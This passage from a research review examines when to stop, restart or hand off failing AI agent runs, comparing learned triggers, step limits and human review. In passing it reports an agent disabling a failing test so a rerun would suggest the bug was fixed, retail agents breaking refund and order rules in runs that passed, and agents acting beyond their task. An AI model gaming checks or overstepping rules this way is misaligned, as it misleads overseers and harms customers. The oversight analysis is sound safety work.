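The AUROC of 0.94 may also overstate the critic's accuracy. It comes from 1,372 samples drawn from just 21 test tasks, so the critic could have scored well by detecting hard tasks or late steps rather than attempts that were going wrong. This would help explain why it did little better than random interventions, and make that result less paradoxical. A critic with 14 billion parameters had a slightly lower AUROC, which suggests that the small amount of training data limited performance.

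### More careful interventions

Both interventions in the study were crude, because the agent lost its last action or got a generic warning without learning what was wrong. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, got better results with specific advice. Their system, LivePlan, uses fixed rules to detect signs of trouble, such as repeating the same action or submitting a patch without testing it. When it finds one, a stronger model reads the recent steps and suggests what to do next.

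On SWE-bench Verified, LivePlan raised the success rate of MiniMax-M2.5 from 74.2% to 79.2%. With LivePlan, the agent solved 28 of the 129 issues it had failed alone (r = 22%) and failed 7 of the 371 it had solved (d = 2%). The break-even failure rate is therefore about 8%. The agent alone failed 26% of the time, so intervening was worthwhile even for a strong agent. Part of the gain may come from the advisor's greater ability, and some of the changes may be due to chance.

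The timing of the advice mattered too. On the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, Liu and colleagues tried asking the same advisor for help every five steps, which rescued 22 issues and lost 17. LivePlan, which used rules to decide when to ask, rescued 21 and lost only 7.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured disruption more directly in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* and found that even a mild interruption can cause an agent that needs no help to fail. They paused Qwen3-14B partway through ALFWorld tasks and continued from the same point with and without an intervention. The model always chose its most likely next word, which removed most of the chance variation. On 93 tasks that the agent would otherwise have solved, making it look around again when it already had correct information caused 6 failures. In a separate set of 67 tasks, telling an agent with correct information to rethink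 its plan lowered the success rate by 14.9 percentage points.

The second look was more useful when the agent had received outdated information. Across 106 tasks, it turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. Xiao and colleagues then trained a policy to predict success with and without the second look, and to intervene only when it seemed likely to help. In 300 new test runs, the policy turned 11 failures into successes and 2 successes into failures, which raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%. It did not intervene in any of the 75 runs where the agent had correct information. A simpler trigger that checked only for signs of bad information intervened about as often and raised the success rate by 2.0 points. The difference between the two gains could be due to chance.

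A correct prediction of failure isn't enough to decide whether to intervene, either. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) continued ALFWorld runs from the same step in several ways, including a hand-off to an expert that knew the solution. Among runs with a predicted failure risk above 70%, handing off was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. The two groups had intermixed risk scores, so no threshold could separate them, with or without calibration.

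They then trained a predictor on what happened after each choice and tested it on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 available to take over. A trigger based on failure risk handed off 48% of the runs, and 37% of all runs succeeded. The new predictor handed off 35%, and 45% of all runs succeeded. Handing off every run led to 40% success, so GPT-5.4 probably took over some runs in which the original agent would have done better. In this setup, failure risk alone was a poor predictor of whether a hand-off would help.

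### Which findings apply to aborts?

The base-rate arithmetic applies to aborts and corrections alike, because both depend on how many alarms fall on failing runs. The break-even formula works differently for aborts. An abort rescues nothing, so r is zero, and d is simply the false-alarm rate. The formula becomes

Δ = −(1 − p)·d,

which is never above zero. The break-even failure rate is 100%. For the trigger with a 5% false-alarm rate, the success rate falls by 3 points when the agent fails 40% of its tasks and by 4.5 points when it fails 10%. These losses have to be weighed against the saved computation.

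The 26-point fall came partly from the way MiniMax-M2.1 reacted to being interrupted. A stopped agent can't react, so the figure is not an estimate of the loss from an abort. The low ceiling on gains and the advice to avoid the first two steps also come from attempts to correct a run rather than stop one. But an early abort carries a similar risk if the trigger fires just before the agent gives a correct answer.

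The same false alarms can do more damage if they end the run instead of triggering a rollback. In the set of 100 HotpotQA questions with 11 disruptions, the agent alone answered 58 correctly and failed 42. The critic intervened three times in 78 of the runs. At most 42 of those runs could have been on questions the agent failed alone, so at least 36 were on questions it answered correctly alone. With rollback, the agent still succeeded on most of these. If each alarm had ended the run, at least 36 successes would have been lost instead of 11.

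Aborts are easier to test than corrections because an operator can replay records of finished runs. Testing a correction requires new runs with the intervention switched on, because old records don't include the agent's response to it.

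## Does a learned trigger beat a fixed step budget?

Replaying recorded runs also makes it easy to test a plain step limit, which needs no trained model. In the most direct comparison so far, one learned trigger saved clearly more tokens than a well-tuned limit, while another did only slightly better.

A fixed step limit works because failing runs tend to last longer than successful ones. Pham and colleagues' coding agent, for example, never succeeded after step 60, so stopping it there would have saved computation without losing any successes.

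A limit also bounds the worst case. A trigger stops a run only if the predicted chance of success falls low enough, so a run that keeps looking promising can go on indefinitely. Faulty software can also keep a run from ending. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a tool that searches agent projects' code for loops that may never end, and manual review confirmed 68 of the 74 cases it reported. A limit on tokens or money ends such a run, and the operator knows in advance the most that a batch of tasks can cost.

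The main drawback of a fixed step limit is that it acts late. To spare 95% of successful runs, it must be set high enough for 95% of them to finish, even if failures are obvious much earlier. If a limit of 60 steps stops runs that would have lasted 80, it saves 20 steps per run, while a trigger that stops the same runs at step 30 saves 50. A fixed limit also doesn't depend on what the agent is doing, so it can cut off a slow run that is about to succeed.

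### Tuning the limit

For a fair comparison, the step limit and the learned trigger need the same false-alarm rate. To tune the limit to a 5% rate, the operator picks a number of steps that 5% of past successful runs exceed. The conformal method can also set this limit, with run length as the score.

Limits set in other ways can lose many more successes. Yang and colleagues tested one proposed by Gao and Peng, which stops a run once it is longer than 75% of the agent's unrestricted runs. On five sets of runs by Qwen3.6-27B, it saved 13% to 21% of the cost and lowered the share of solved tasks by 8 to 16 percentage points. The limit is designed to stop about a quarter of runs, so roughly a third to two-thirds of the runs it stopped would have succeeded. If the agent would otherwise solve two-thirds of its tasks, the limit stops 12% to 24% of the runs that would have succeeded. A trigger that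 stops only 5% of those runs would look much safer, but mostly because this limit is too strict.

Much of the loss came from discarding unfinished work. When the agent instead submitted its current patch at the limit, the loss was at most 4.3 points for the same saving. Stopping when the agent's own tests first passed saved more (26% to 31%) and lost at most 3 points on these runs, but it lost 3.9 points on new tasks.

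Gao and Peng also proposed a more flexible limit. As *EET* (2026) describes it, the agent first gets enough turns to cover a quarter of past runs. If it needs more, it gets one extension, up to the median length of past runs. Old records can't show how well this works, because the agent receives a message about the extension and may change what it does next.

### FailFast against a tuned limit

Wang and colleagues compared FailFast, their text-reading monitor, with AgentStop and a tuned step limit, using five runs on each of 100 SWE-bench Verified issues. They set the same false-alarm targets for all three methods. They also let AgentStop check after every step instead of once, which caught more failures. Pham and colleagues had compared AgentStop with stopping runs at random, which is easier to beat than a tuned limit.

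Each cell below gives the share of failures caught, followed by the share of all tokens saved.

| Agent | False-alarm target | FailFast | AgentStop | Tuned limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5% | 34.7% / 15.7% | 35.1% / 10.2% | 34.7% / 10.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25% | 72.2% / 50.1% | 62.9% / 43.8% | 57.1% / 38.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5% | 30.5% / 20.4% | 21.0% / 12.5% | 19.8% / 11.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 25% | 68.3% / 49.0% | 54.5% / 37.2% | 50.9% / 33.7% |
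| Gemma4-31B | 5% | 27.2% / 14.6% | 23.8% / 10.3% | 20.8% / 10.0% |
| Gemma4-31B | 25% | 57.4% / 32.3% | 51.5% / 27.5% | 51.5% / 27.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5% | 22.7% / 16.0% | not usable | 17.8% / 12.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 44.8% / 37.1% | not usable | 32.5% / 30.2% |

With Qwen3.6-27B, 333 of the 500 runs would have succeeded and 167 would have failed. At the 5% target, each method stopped 16 of the runs that would have succeeded. FailFast stopped 51 of the runs that would have failed, AgentStop stopped 35 and the limit stopped 33.

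On Qwen3.5-9B at the same target, the three methods caught almost the same share of failures. FailFast and the limit each stopped 20.4% of runs with the same precision, but FailFast stopped runs earlier, so it saved 15.7% of tokens, compared with 10.9% for the limit. Wang and colleagues suggest that the weaker model had a few extremely long failures that any rule based on length would catch.

AgentStop's advantage over the limit was small. Across the three open-weight agents and five false-alarm targets, the share of all tokens it saved ranged from 0.7 percentage points below the limit's to 5.5 points above. On Gemma4-31B, it matched the limit exactly on every reported measure at the 20% and 25% targets, which suggests it was relying on run length alone. It may have been at a disadvantage there because Wang and colleagues trained it on runs by Qwen3.6-27B, and token probabilities can mean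 different things in different models. But even on Qwen3.6-27B, it saved only 1.1 to 3.5 points more than the limit. It could not monitor Gemini 3 Flash at all, because Google's service does not provide the token probabilities.

FailFast saved 4.0 to 15.3 points more than the limit across all four agents and all five targets. It also caught significantly more failures in 14 of 15 comparisons on the open-weight agents. The significance test somewhat overstates the certainty because it treats all 500 runs as independent, while five attempts at the same issue tend to resemble each other.

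These results also show that FailFast can transfer to new models, because its training runs all came from Qwen3.6-27B and only its threshold changed for each agent. Training it on the monitored agent's own runs raised savings at the 5% target from 15.7% to 27.4% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 14.6% to 22.8% for Gemma4-31B. On Gemma, the retrained monitor caught slightly fewer failures (25.9% against 27.2%), so the extra savings must have come from stopping runs earlier.

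Running FailFast adds only 0.1% to 0.6% to the computation, but collecting its training data took 3,850 runs. On Qwen3.6-27B at the 5% target, FailFast saves 9 percentage points more tokens than the fixed step limit, so it would take about 43,000 further runs to save as many tokens as the training runs used. Collecting three runs per issue instead of 11 would probably be enough at this target, since training on the smaller set reduced the share of failures caught only from 30.5% to 29.3%. If the resulting monitor saved about as many tokens per run, it would make up for its training runs after roughly 12,000 runs. A company that already keeps graded records of its agents' work can skip most of the data collection.

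FailFast also uses the step count as an input, so the comparison measures how much the text of a run helps beyond its step count. Every run already had a limit of 100 steps, so the savings are in addition to any from that limit. All the runs used one benchmark and one scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, so FailFast's advantage could be smaller with others.

### When a limit is too tight

A tight limit can make an agent look less capable than it is. *EpiBench* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research tasks that require finding several papers and combining evidence from their figures and tables. Agents were limited to 5, 10 or 15 tool calls. Success rose from 5 to 10 calls, then leveled off. The share of tasks that failed because the agent ran out of calls also dropped sharply at first and then changed little. A limit of 5 therefore cut off useful work, while raising it from 10 to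 15 mostly prolonged runs that still failed.

The right limit also depends on the task. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested four open-weight agents on answering clinical questions by searching the medical literature, with a limit of 40 messages. When the agents could find a recent Cochrane review (a systematic summary of the medical evidence) that answered the question, only 11 of 780 runs reached the limit. When the search tools hid that review, 43 of 160 runs ended without an answer. One agent, ornith-1.5, answered only 20 of 40 questions.

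Gumus then reran three of the agents with a limit of 80 messages on the 24 questions where at least one agent had run out of messages. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Agent | Answers with 40 messages | Answers with 80 | Average score with 40 | Average score with 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| muse-glimmer | 11 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 0.275 | 0.569 |
| qwen3.8 | 15 of 24 | 20 of 24 | 0.379 | 0.451 |
| ornith-1.5 | 4 of 24 | 17 of 24 | 0.113 | 0.400 |

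The fourth agent, nemotron-3.5-super, had a clear lead with 40 messages and scored 0.562 on these questions. With 80 messages, muse-glimmer reached about the same level. Gumus therefore did not treat the original ranking as a property of the models.

The larger limit accounts for only part of the improvement. Of the 42 runs by these three agents that had reached the limit, 15 finished within 40 messages on the second try, so chance played a role in the first result. The reruns also used a larger context window and a slightly different sampling setting.

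At least 99.5% of the searches by agents that ran out of budget were distinct, but these agents typically made 22 searches and opened articles only three times. A detector for repeated actions would have missed this pattern, while a monitor that reads the run might detect an agent that keeps searching without reading. The limit applied equally to these runs and to runs that were close to an answer.

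*UserSWE* (2026) found a similar change in rankings when coding agents worked with simulated users. Its limit counts conversation turns, and each turn can include many agent steps. Of the four leading agents, GPT-6 Astra had solved the fewest tasks through the third turn and the most by the eighth. All four ended within six points of each other, so which one looked best depended on the number of turns.

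A tight limit also affects a predictor's training data, because a run that would have succeeded at step 120 counts as a failure under a 100-step limit. The predictor therefore learns the chance of success within that limit. If the operator later raises the limit, the old predictions may be too low for slow runs.

### Letting the agent decide

The agent could also decide for itself when to quit, which needs neither a separate monitor nor a fixed limit. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested this with five models on SWE-bench, a search task, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a simulated warehouse business. They recorded complete runs, then showed each model prefixes of its own runs and asked it either to estimate how much more of its budget it would need or to say that success was impossible. They then calculated what would have happened if each run had ended the first time the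 model said success was impossible.

| Model | Failed runs stopped | Tokens saved in failed runs | False-abort rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 28.2% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 38.8% | 4.9% |

These figures look better than FailFast's, but the two sets measure different things. The savings here are a share of the tokens in failed runs only, without subtracting the tokens used to ask the question at every turn. The false-abort rate is measured per prefix, so a successful run with ten checks has ten chances to end too early. The rate also seems to include prefixes from failed runs, which would make it too low. Qwen3-235B solved only about 9 of 128 Sokoban puzzles, and its runs averaged 11 turns, so its successful runs can hardly have supplied all 1,038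 prefixes used to calculate its Sokoban rate.

Lin and colleagues also report that stopping lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. If half the runs would have succeeded, that is a false-alarm rate of about 3% to 8%.

The warehouse simulation contributed much of the savings. Lin and colleagues gave half of its runs unreachable targets, and early stopping saved 42% to 91% of the tokens in the simulation's failed runs. On SWE-bench, the savings ranged from 7.0% to 50.7%, with no false aborts among the 512 prefixes they checked for each model. The SWE-bench results are promising, but each model had only 18 to 40 failed runs. Qwen3-235B failed most often and stopped early in only 5 of its 40 failed runs.

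The models usually predicted failure late. On failed runs, they still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this share fell sharply only in the last fifth. The prompt also included how much of the budget they had used, so some late answers of "impossible" may mean only that the budget was running out, which a step counter could also detect.

*Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that could quit. In one version, the prompt told the agent to output "EXIT" when the task seemed complete or, in a stricter wording, when more progress seemed unlikely. In the other, a separate call to the same model after each step returned yes or no on whether to stop the run. The table gives the success rate and average number of steps on 134 household tasks from ALFWorld, with a limit of 40 steps.

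| Model | No early exit | Exit action | Separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.1%, 33.4 steps | 14.2%, 15.9 steps | 20.9%, 9.6 steps |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.1%, 19.0 steps | 61.2%, 13.8 steps | 70.2%, 13.4 steps |
| Mistral-7B | 20.9%, 34.8 steps | 14.9%, 23.9 steps | 11.2%, 24.9 steps |
| Mistral-24B | 58.2%, 25.9 steps | 31.3%, 17.4 steps | 57.5%, 20.5 steps |

With the exit action, Mistral-24B took a third fewer steps but lost almost half of its successes. The separate check saved a fifth of the steps, with only one fewer success. But on BabyAI, a set of navigation tasks, the check cut Llama-3.1-8B's average run from 27.1 steps to 6.6, and the success rate fell from 41.1% to 16.1%.

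Requiring the check and the agent to agree preserved more successes on ALFWorld with three of the four models, but saved fewer steps. With Llama-3.1-70B, the success rate rose to 80.6%, a gain of six tasks that could be due to chance or the changed prompt.

These are older models, and newer ones may judge their own progress better. A more lasting problem is that a yes-or-no decision has no threshold to adjust. Lu and colleagues could only choose between a stricter and a more lenient prompt, and the better choice differed between models. An operator who wants to lose at most 5% of successes can tune a step limit or a trigger to that rate, but can't directly do the same with an agent's decision to quit. Neither study compared quitting with a step limit tuned to the same false-alarm rate, so neither shows that an agent's own judgment is more useful than counting its steps.

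### A trigger inside a generous limit

A learned trigger and a fixed step limit work well together. The trigger can stop a failing run early, and the limit caps the run's length if the trigger doesn't fire. A trigger can easily fail to fire on a new scaffold, as happened with EarlyEval.

The step limit should be generous, because any success it cuts off adds to the false alarms. If an operator accepts a total false-alarm rate of 5%, the limit could be a length that only 1% of successful runs exceed, which leaves 4% for the trigger. The total then can't exceed 5%. Replaying old runs with both rules gives the actual rate if those runs had a higher limit or none. Otherwise, the records leave out runs that would have succeeded after the old limit.

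An operator with few graded runs can start with a fixed step limit alone. Setting the limit requires only the lengths of successful runs, and it provides a baseline for judging any later trigger. AgentStop's results on Gemma show that a trigger can catch half of all failures and still do no better than a step limit.

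## What should happen after the trigger fires?

Aborting after a false alarm loses a run that would have succeeded, but restarting can recover most of those successes. Wang and colleagues measured restarts on the same 500 Qwen3.6-27B runs they used to compare FailFast with a step limit. At a false-alarm target of 25%, FailFast stopped 194 runs, of which 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded. The abort row below is calculated from those counts.

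| Response to the alarm | Successful runs | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| None, every run finishes | 333 of 500 (66.6%) | 100% |
| Abort | 253 of 500 (50.6%) | 51% |
| Cold restart | 334 of 500 (66.8%) | 118% |
| RestartSmart | 359 of 500 (71.8%) | 144% |

A cold restart keeps nothing from the first run, while RestartSmart, the method by Wang and colleagues, keeps the code edits. RestartSmart raised the success rate by 5.2 percentage points but used 43.8% more tokens, so each additional success took as many tokens as 8.4 average runs.

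### Restarting with the old edits

The new run starts in a clean copy of the project, with a fresh step budget and none of the old conversation. A small tool lets the agent view, apply or remove the first run's edits. The edits are not applied at first, and the prompt describes them as an unverified lead from a stopped attempt. Wang and colleagues chose not to include a written summary of the first run because they had noticed that summaries led the new run to repeat the same faulty reasoning.

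RestartSmart's edits helped most after false alarms. Of the 80 runs that FailFast had wrongly stopped, 7 failed after RestartSmart and 22 failed after a cold restart. RestartSmart also turned 33 of the 114 failures into successes, compared with 23 for a cold restart.

These rates explain why a looser threshold helps RestartSmart but not a cold restart. The break-even formula for interventions, d/(r + d), gives the failure rate above which restarting a group of runs adds successes. This rate is 0.088/(0.289 + 0.088) = 23% for RestartSmart and 0.275/(0.202 + 0.275) = 58% for a cold restart. When Wang and colleagues raised the false-alarm target from 10% to 25%, FailFast stopped another 85 runs, of which about 45% would have failed. Because 45% is above RestartSmart's break-even rate but below the cold restart's, RestartSmart's gain grew from 3.2 to 5.2 points, while the cold restart's shrank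 from 0.6 to 0.2. At a 5% target, FailFast catches only 51 failing runs, so there are few to recover.

The looser threshold did not help the other two models. Qwen3.5-9B gained 4.0 points at the 10% target and 3.8 at 25%. Gemma4-31B gained 3.0 points at both, but its extra tokens rose from 20.5% to 36.9%. At the 10% target, each additional success with a cold restart took the equivalent of about 5 average runs for Qwen3.5-9B and 4 for Gemma4-31B, compared with 9 and 7 with RestartSmart. An operator with a tight budget might reasonably prefer the cold restart, even though it solves fewer tasks.

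Both kinds of restart used more tokens than stopping runs had saved. On Qwen3.6-27B at the 25% target, stopping runs saved 49% of all tokens, but the cold restarts then used about 67%. Only 39% of runs were restarted, so the average restart used about 1.7 times as many tokens as the average run, probably because the trigger mostly stops hard tasks. Restarts therefore need a large budget, which fits their poor results under the tight caps that Srinivasan and colleagues tested.

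### Switching to a stronger model

Restarting with the same model does little for a task that the model never solves. *Atropos* (Kim and Yoo, 2026) moves such tasks to a stronger model partway through. A cheap model first attempts each task 5 or 10 times in parallel, and the system merges the attempts into a graph that records which steps the agent took and how often one followed another. At half the step limit, a neural network uses the graph to predict whether the attempts will succeed as a group. If it predicts failure, the stronger model receives the history of every unfinished attempt and continues from there. The history is all the stronger model needs, because language models keep no memory between calls.

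The table gives the number of tasks solved and the total cost. The last column is a calculated baseline in which randomly chosen tasks go to the strong model from the start. The share of tasks sent to the strong model is set so that the total cost matches that of Atropos.

| Agent and task | Cheap model | Atropos | Strong model | Random share, same cost as Atropos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoFL, locating 428 bugs | 120 for $3 | 171 for $69 | 230 for $289 | about 146 |
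| AutoCodeRover, locating the code behind 500 issues | 111 for $130 | 160 for $442 | 206 for $531 | about 185 |
| RepairAgent, fixing 305 bugs | 117 for $323 | 146 for $1,617 | 185 for $2,498 | about 157 |

On AutoFL, Atropos achieved 74% of GPT-4o's result for 24% of the cost, clearly better than the random baseline. On the other two agents, AutoCodeRover and RepairAgent, a random split would have solved more tasks for the same money. Kim and Yoo explain that GPT-4 often finishes an AutoCodeRover task in a few steps, so the cheap model's steps add cost without replacing much of GPT-4's work. The RepairAgent comparison is less certain because they extrapolated GPT-4o's results from one attempt per bug.

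Their breakdown of outcomes shows that switching rescued up to 27.57% of all AutoFL tasks, though their abstract describes this figure as a share of the runs predicted to fail. The figure comes from a variant in which GPT-4o makes all ten attempts from scratch. The cheap models, such as Llama-3-8B, are also old. A current small model would solve more tasks alone and might leave the strong model a better history to continue from.

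The system in *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) hands over single steps instead of the rest of the run. A small model on the user's device proposes each action, and a predictor estimates the chance that the action is wrong. The device carries out actions with a low estimate and checks doubtful ones once more. If the estimate is high, a stronger model in the cloud chooses the action instead, and the small model then resumes.

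Younesi tested this method, called StepGate, on 100 scripted tasks that involved calendars, email, files and search and took an average of 4.1 steps. The small model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Qwen2.5-7B stood in for the cloud model.

| Method | Tasks completed | Actions by the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 48% | 0% |
| One model chosen per task | 57% | 30% |
| Random steps to the stronger model | 60% | 30% |
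| StepGate | 69% | 30% |
| Stronger model only | 82% | 100% |

StepGate recovered more than 60% of the gap between the two models. But it beat random hand-offs by only 9 points (95% interval −0.6 to 18.8), so the gain may come largely from using the stronger model at all, rather than from choosing when to use it. The benefit also shrinks as the small model improves. In a separate test of single actions, a 3-billion-parameter model was right 88.5% of the time alone, 90.4% with a learned gate, and 90.8% with random hand-offs.

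### When the helper is a person

Ren and colleagues control how often a robot goes wrong by having it ask for help. A language model lists four possible next actions, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability. Before deployment, the developers collect about 400 situations with known correct actions and record the probability the model gave the correct one. For a target of 85%, they choose a threshold that about 85% of these probabilities meet.

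Suppose the threshold is 0.2, and the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.6 and the metal bowl 0.3. Both options stay on the list, so the robot asks which bowl to use. If the plastic bowl had 0.9, it would be the only option left, and the robot would act without asking. As long as people answer correctly, the robot chooses wrongly only when the correct option falls below the threshold, which happens about 15% of the time. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the lowest probability the model gave the correct action at any step, much as a trigger with several gates uses a run's lowest score.

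The guarantee holds for a poor model too, but a poor model asks for help more often. At the same 85% target on kitchen tasks, GPT-3.5 needed help in 86% of cases and Google's PaLM-2L in 67%. Even with the better model, a robot arm sorting toy food at a 75% target asked at least once in 92% of trials. It completed 74% of the trials, compared with 38% without help. The guarantee covers only the choice of action. In the kitchen, the robot chose correctly 87% of the time but completed 76% of the tasks.

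A person can quickly answer a robot that asks "which bowl?" A low success estimate for a coding run doesn't come with a question, so the reviewer first has to find out what went wrong. The agent could supply the question itself, but agents often don't notice what information they are missing, as Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) found in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. The researchers removed three to five pieces of information from each of 300 coding and database tasks and gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated human.

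Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had complete information, but only 39% when it had to ask for the missing pieces. It asked about 61% of the missing pieces, and 54% of its questions were relevant. On the coding tasks, none of the four models asked about more than 37% of the missing pieces, and the best solved about 9% of the tasks. Current agents may do better, because these models date from early 2026 and Trinh and colleagues showed that training can improve a model's questions.

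The best evidence from real use is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers 500,000 interactive sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped to let the user choose between approaches in 35% of cases, and to get credentials or access in 12%. Anthropic lists five common reasons for stopping, and expecting to fail is not among them. Users do seem to notice when a run is making no progress, since 17% of their interruptions were because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments, and the data can't show whether its questions led to better results.

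### Reviewers' attention

No trial seems to have tested how reviewers respond to a success predictor's alarms at different false-alarm rates, so nobody knows how many false alarms it takes before reviewers stop reading carefully. The nearest evidence comes from permission prompts, where software asks the user to approve an action.

People often approve actions that they should reject. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a 2026 study, human participants approved between 40% and 67% of prompts for actions that went beyond the agent's task, depending on the permission system. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the three systems showed people different sets of actions, so the figures don't show which system works best. They do suggest that a hand-off to a human can fail even when the trigger fires correctly.

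Prompts can also be so frequent or unclear that people turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without approval, which some users do to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Interviews or surveys alone can't easily show whether people approve because they are tired or because they trust the agent.

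People who turn off approval prompts may still be paying attention. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have moved from checking every action to watching for trouble, and an alarm on failing runs could help them notice it.

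*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates the trade-off with two imaginary monitors, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and one that sends five hundred. A reviewer who has just approved three hundred harmless actions may approve a dangerous one without reading it, so the second monitor may not be safer even though it sends more actions for review. The paper argues this point but does not measure it. If it holds for failure alarms, a looser threshold could flag more failures and still result in reviewers catching fewer.

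### A threshold becomes a queue

Reviewers also have limited time. Suppose one person needs ten minutes per alarm on average, so can handle six an hour. If alarms arrive at random and handling times vary in the way that simple queueing models assume, then

average time until an alarm is resolved = 1/(μ − λ),

where μ is the number of alarms the reviewer can handle per hour and λ is the number that arrive. For an operator with 50 runs an hour:

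| Share of runs flagged | Alarms per hour | Average time until resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3 | 20 minutes |
| 10% | 5 | 1 hour |
| 11.4% | 5.7 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 12% or more | 6 or more | grows without limit |

The delay more than triples when the trigger flags 11.4% of runs instead of 10%. A limit on false alarms doesn't prevent this, because correct alarms take up the reviewer's time too. If 40% of runs fail, a trigger that catches 90% of failures and stops 5% of the runs that would have succeeded flags 39% of all runs.

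The threshold should also depend on the delay. A hand-off is worth less if nobody looks at it for three hours, so the value of stopping, r in the earlier cost rule, falls as the queue grows. When the reviewer is busy, agents should hand off only the runs least likely to succeed. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a similar practice at OpenTable, a restaurant-booking service, which can adjust the escalation thresholds of its customer-service agents when staff are short.

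In one model, several agents share one person, who is available only some of the time. An agent that lacks a piece of information can search for it, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because it can do that work while it waits. It can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no method of ranking agents separately gives the best order for answering their questions, because the right choice depends on everything in the queue. An operator who always shows the reviewer the run with the lowest success estimate may therefore use the reviewer's time badly. Their alternative estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. Across 864 simulated cases, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18% to 31% lower than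 that of three common rules for when to ask. They also tested it with language-model agents on purchasing tasks, but not with an organization's real staff. They assume that the reviewer always answers correctly, which the evidence on permission prompts makes doubtful.

### What to pass on

Whoever takes over needs enough information to continue, but too much of the old run can mislead a new model. Kim and Yoo pass on the entire history, and note that switching later gives the strong model more of the weak model's reasoning. Wang and colleagues pass on only the code edits. Younesi's hand-off contains the current goal, a short summary of the state, the proposed action with the reasons for doubt, and only the tool descriptions and results needed for the decision. In a test of single actions, StepGate sent the cloud model an average of 134.5 tokens per task, compared with 475 when the cloud model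 handled every action. No study seems to have compared these hand-offs on the same tasks.

The hand-off should include a description of the obstacle, the evidence for it and the help the agent needs, as in the tickets that Chen and colleagues had their agents file. It should also list everything the agent changed. In the sqlparse run, the agent had disabled the failing test, so a colleague who only reran the tests could have concluded that the bug was fixed.

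Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose a standard format for such records. It keeps a permanent log of who assigned a task, what evidence the agent used and how a person changed the result. It also separates a deliberate decision not to proceed from a timeout or a crash. Operators need this distinction to learn from alarms, because a crashed run provides little evidence about whether the trigger was right. The protocol is a company's draft, and the paper describes software that implements it but gives no evidence that it improves hand-offs.

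### Files, accounts and half-finished transactions

The alarm often fires at a bad time to stop, because the agent may be halfway through an edit. RestartSmart lets the old run continue until it has made its next edit and then gone five steps without another. At the 25% target on Qwen3.6-27B, this reduced the share of false alarms that ended in failure from 18.8% to 8.8%. At the 10% target, it raised the overall success rate by only 0.2 points. The extra steps are one reason RestartSmart uses more tokens than a cold restart.

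An operator can save a copy of the files before the run and record the agent's edits as a patch. The next person or model can then start from the original and choose which edits to keep. RestartSmart's patch leaves out files that the agent created, so an operator who copies the method should check whether any of those files are needed.

Accounts and transactions are harder, and the studies of early stopping offer almost no guidance because their agents mostly worked in disposable copies of projects or simulated services. In one of the simulated retail tasks that Huang and colleagues examined, a customer wanted to exchange a pair of boots, and preferred the exchange to a return if it was not possible to do both. The agent attempted a return first, which changed the order's status and blocked the exchange. A person who took over at that point would have been unable to make the exchange the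 customer preferred.

A sensible rule is to stop the agent only after it has completed or undone the current transaction. If neither is possible, the hand-off has to include a list of which parts went through, because the next agent might otherwise repeat a refund. The operator should also end any background processes and withdraw the stopped agent's access to accounts. CHAP includes commands to save a state and return to it, but such commands cannot recall an email that a customer has already read.

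### Success is not safety

A run can pass its final check even if the agent did something it should not have done. Huang and colleagues found rule violations in 21 of 265 successful retail runs (8%) and 19 of 94 failed runs (20%). The rate was higher in failed runs, but more than half of the runs with a violation were successful. Even a perfect success trigger, which stopped every failing run before it did any harm, would not have stopped those 21 successful runs.

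In 12 of the 21, the agent broke the rule about acting on an order only when the order's status allows it, and in 6 it broke the rule about where refunds may go. Some of these violations may have been harmless. But in five of the successful runs, the store's software accepted every action, so neither the software nor the final check would have alerted anyone.

A stronger model can still make wrong and risky calls. In Younesi's test of single actions, the small model alone made such calls in 8 of 52 cases, and the stronger model alone did so in 2.

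A harmful or irreversible action therefore needs its own trigger. Suppose an action has a probability h of causing harm worth D, asking a person costs k, and the person catches a share v of the mistakes. Asking is worthwhile when

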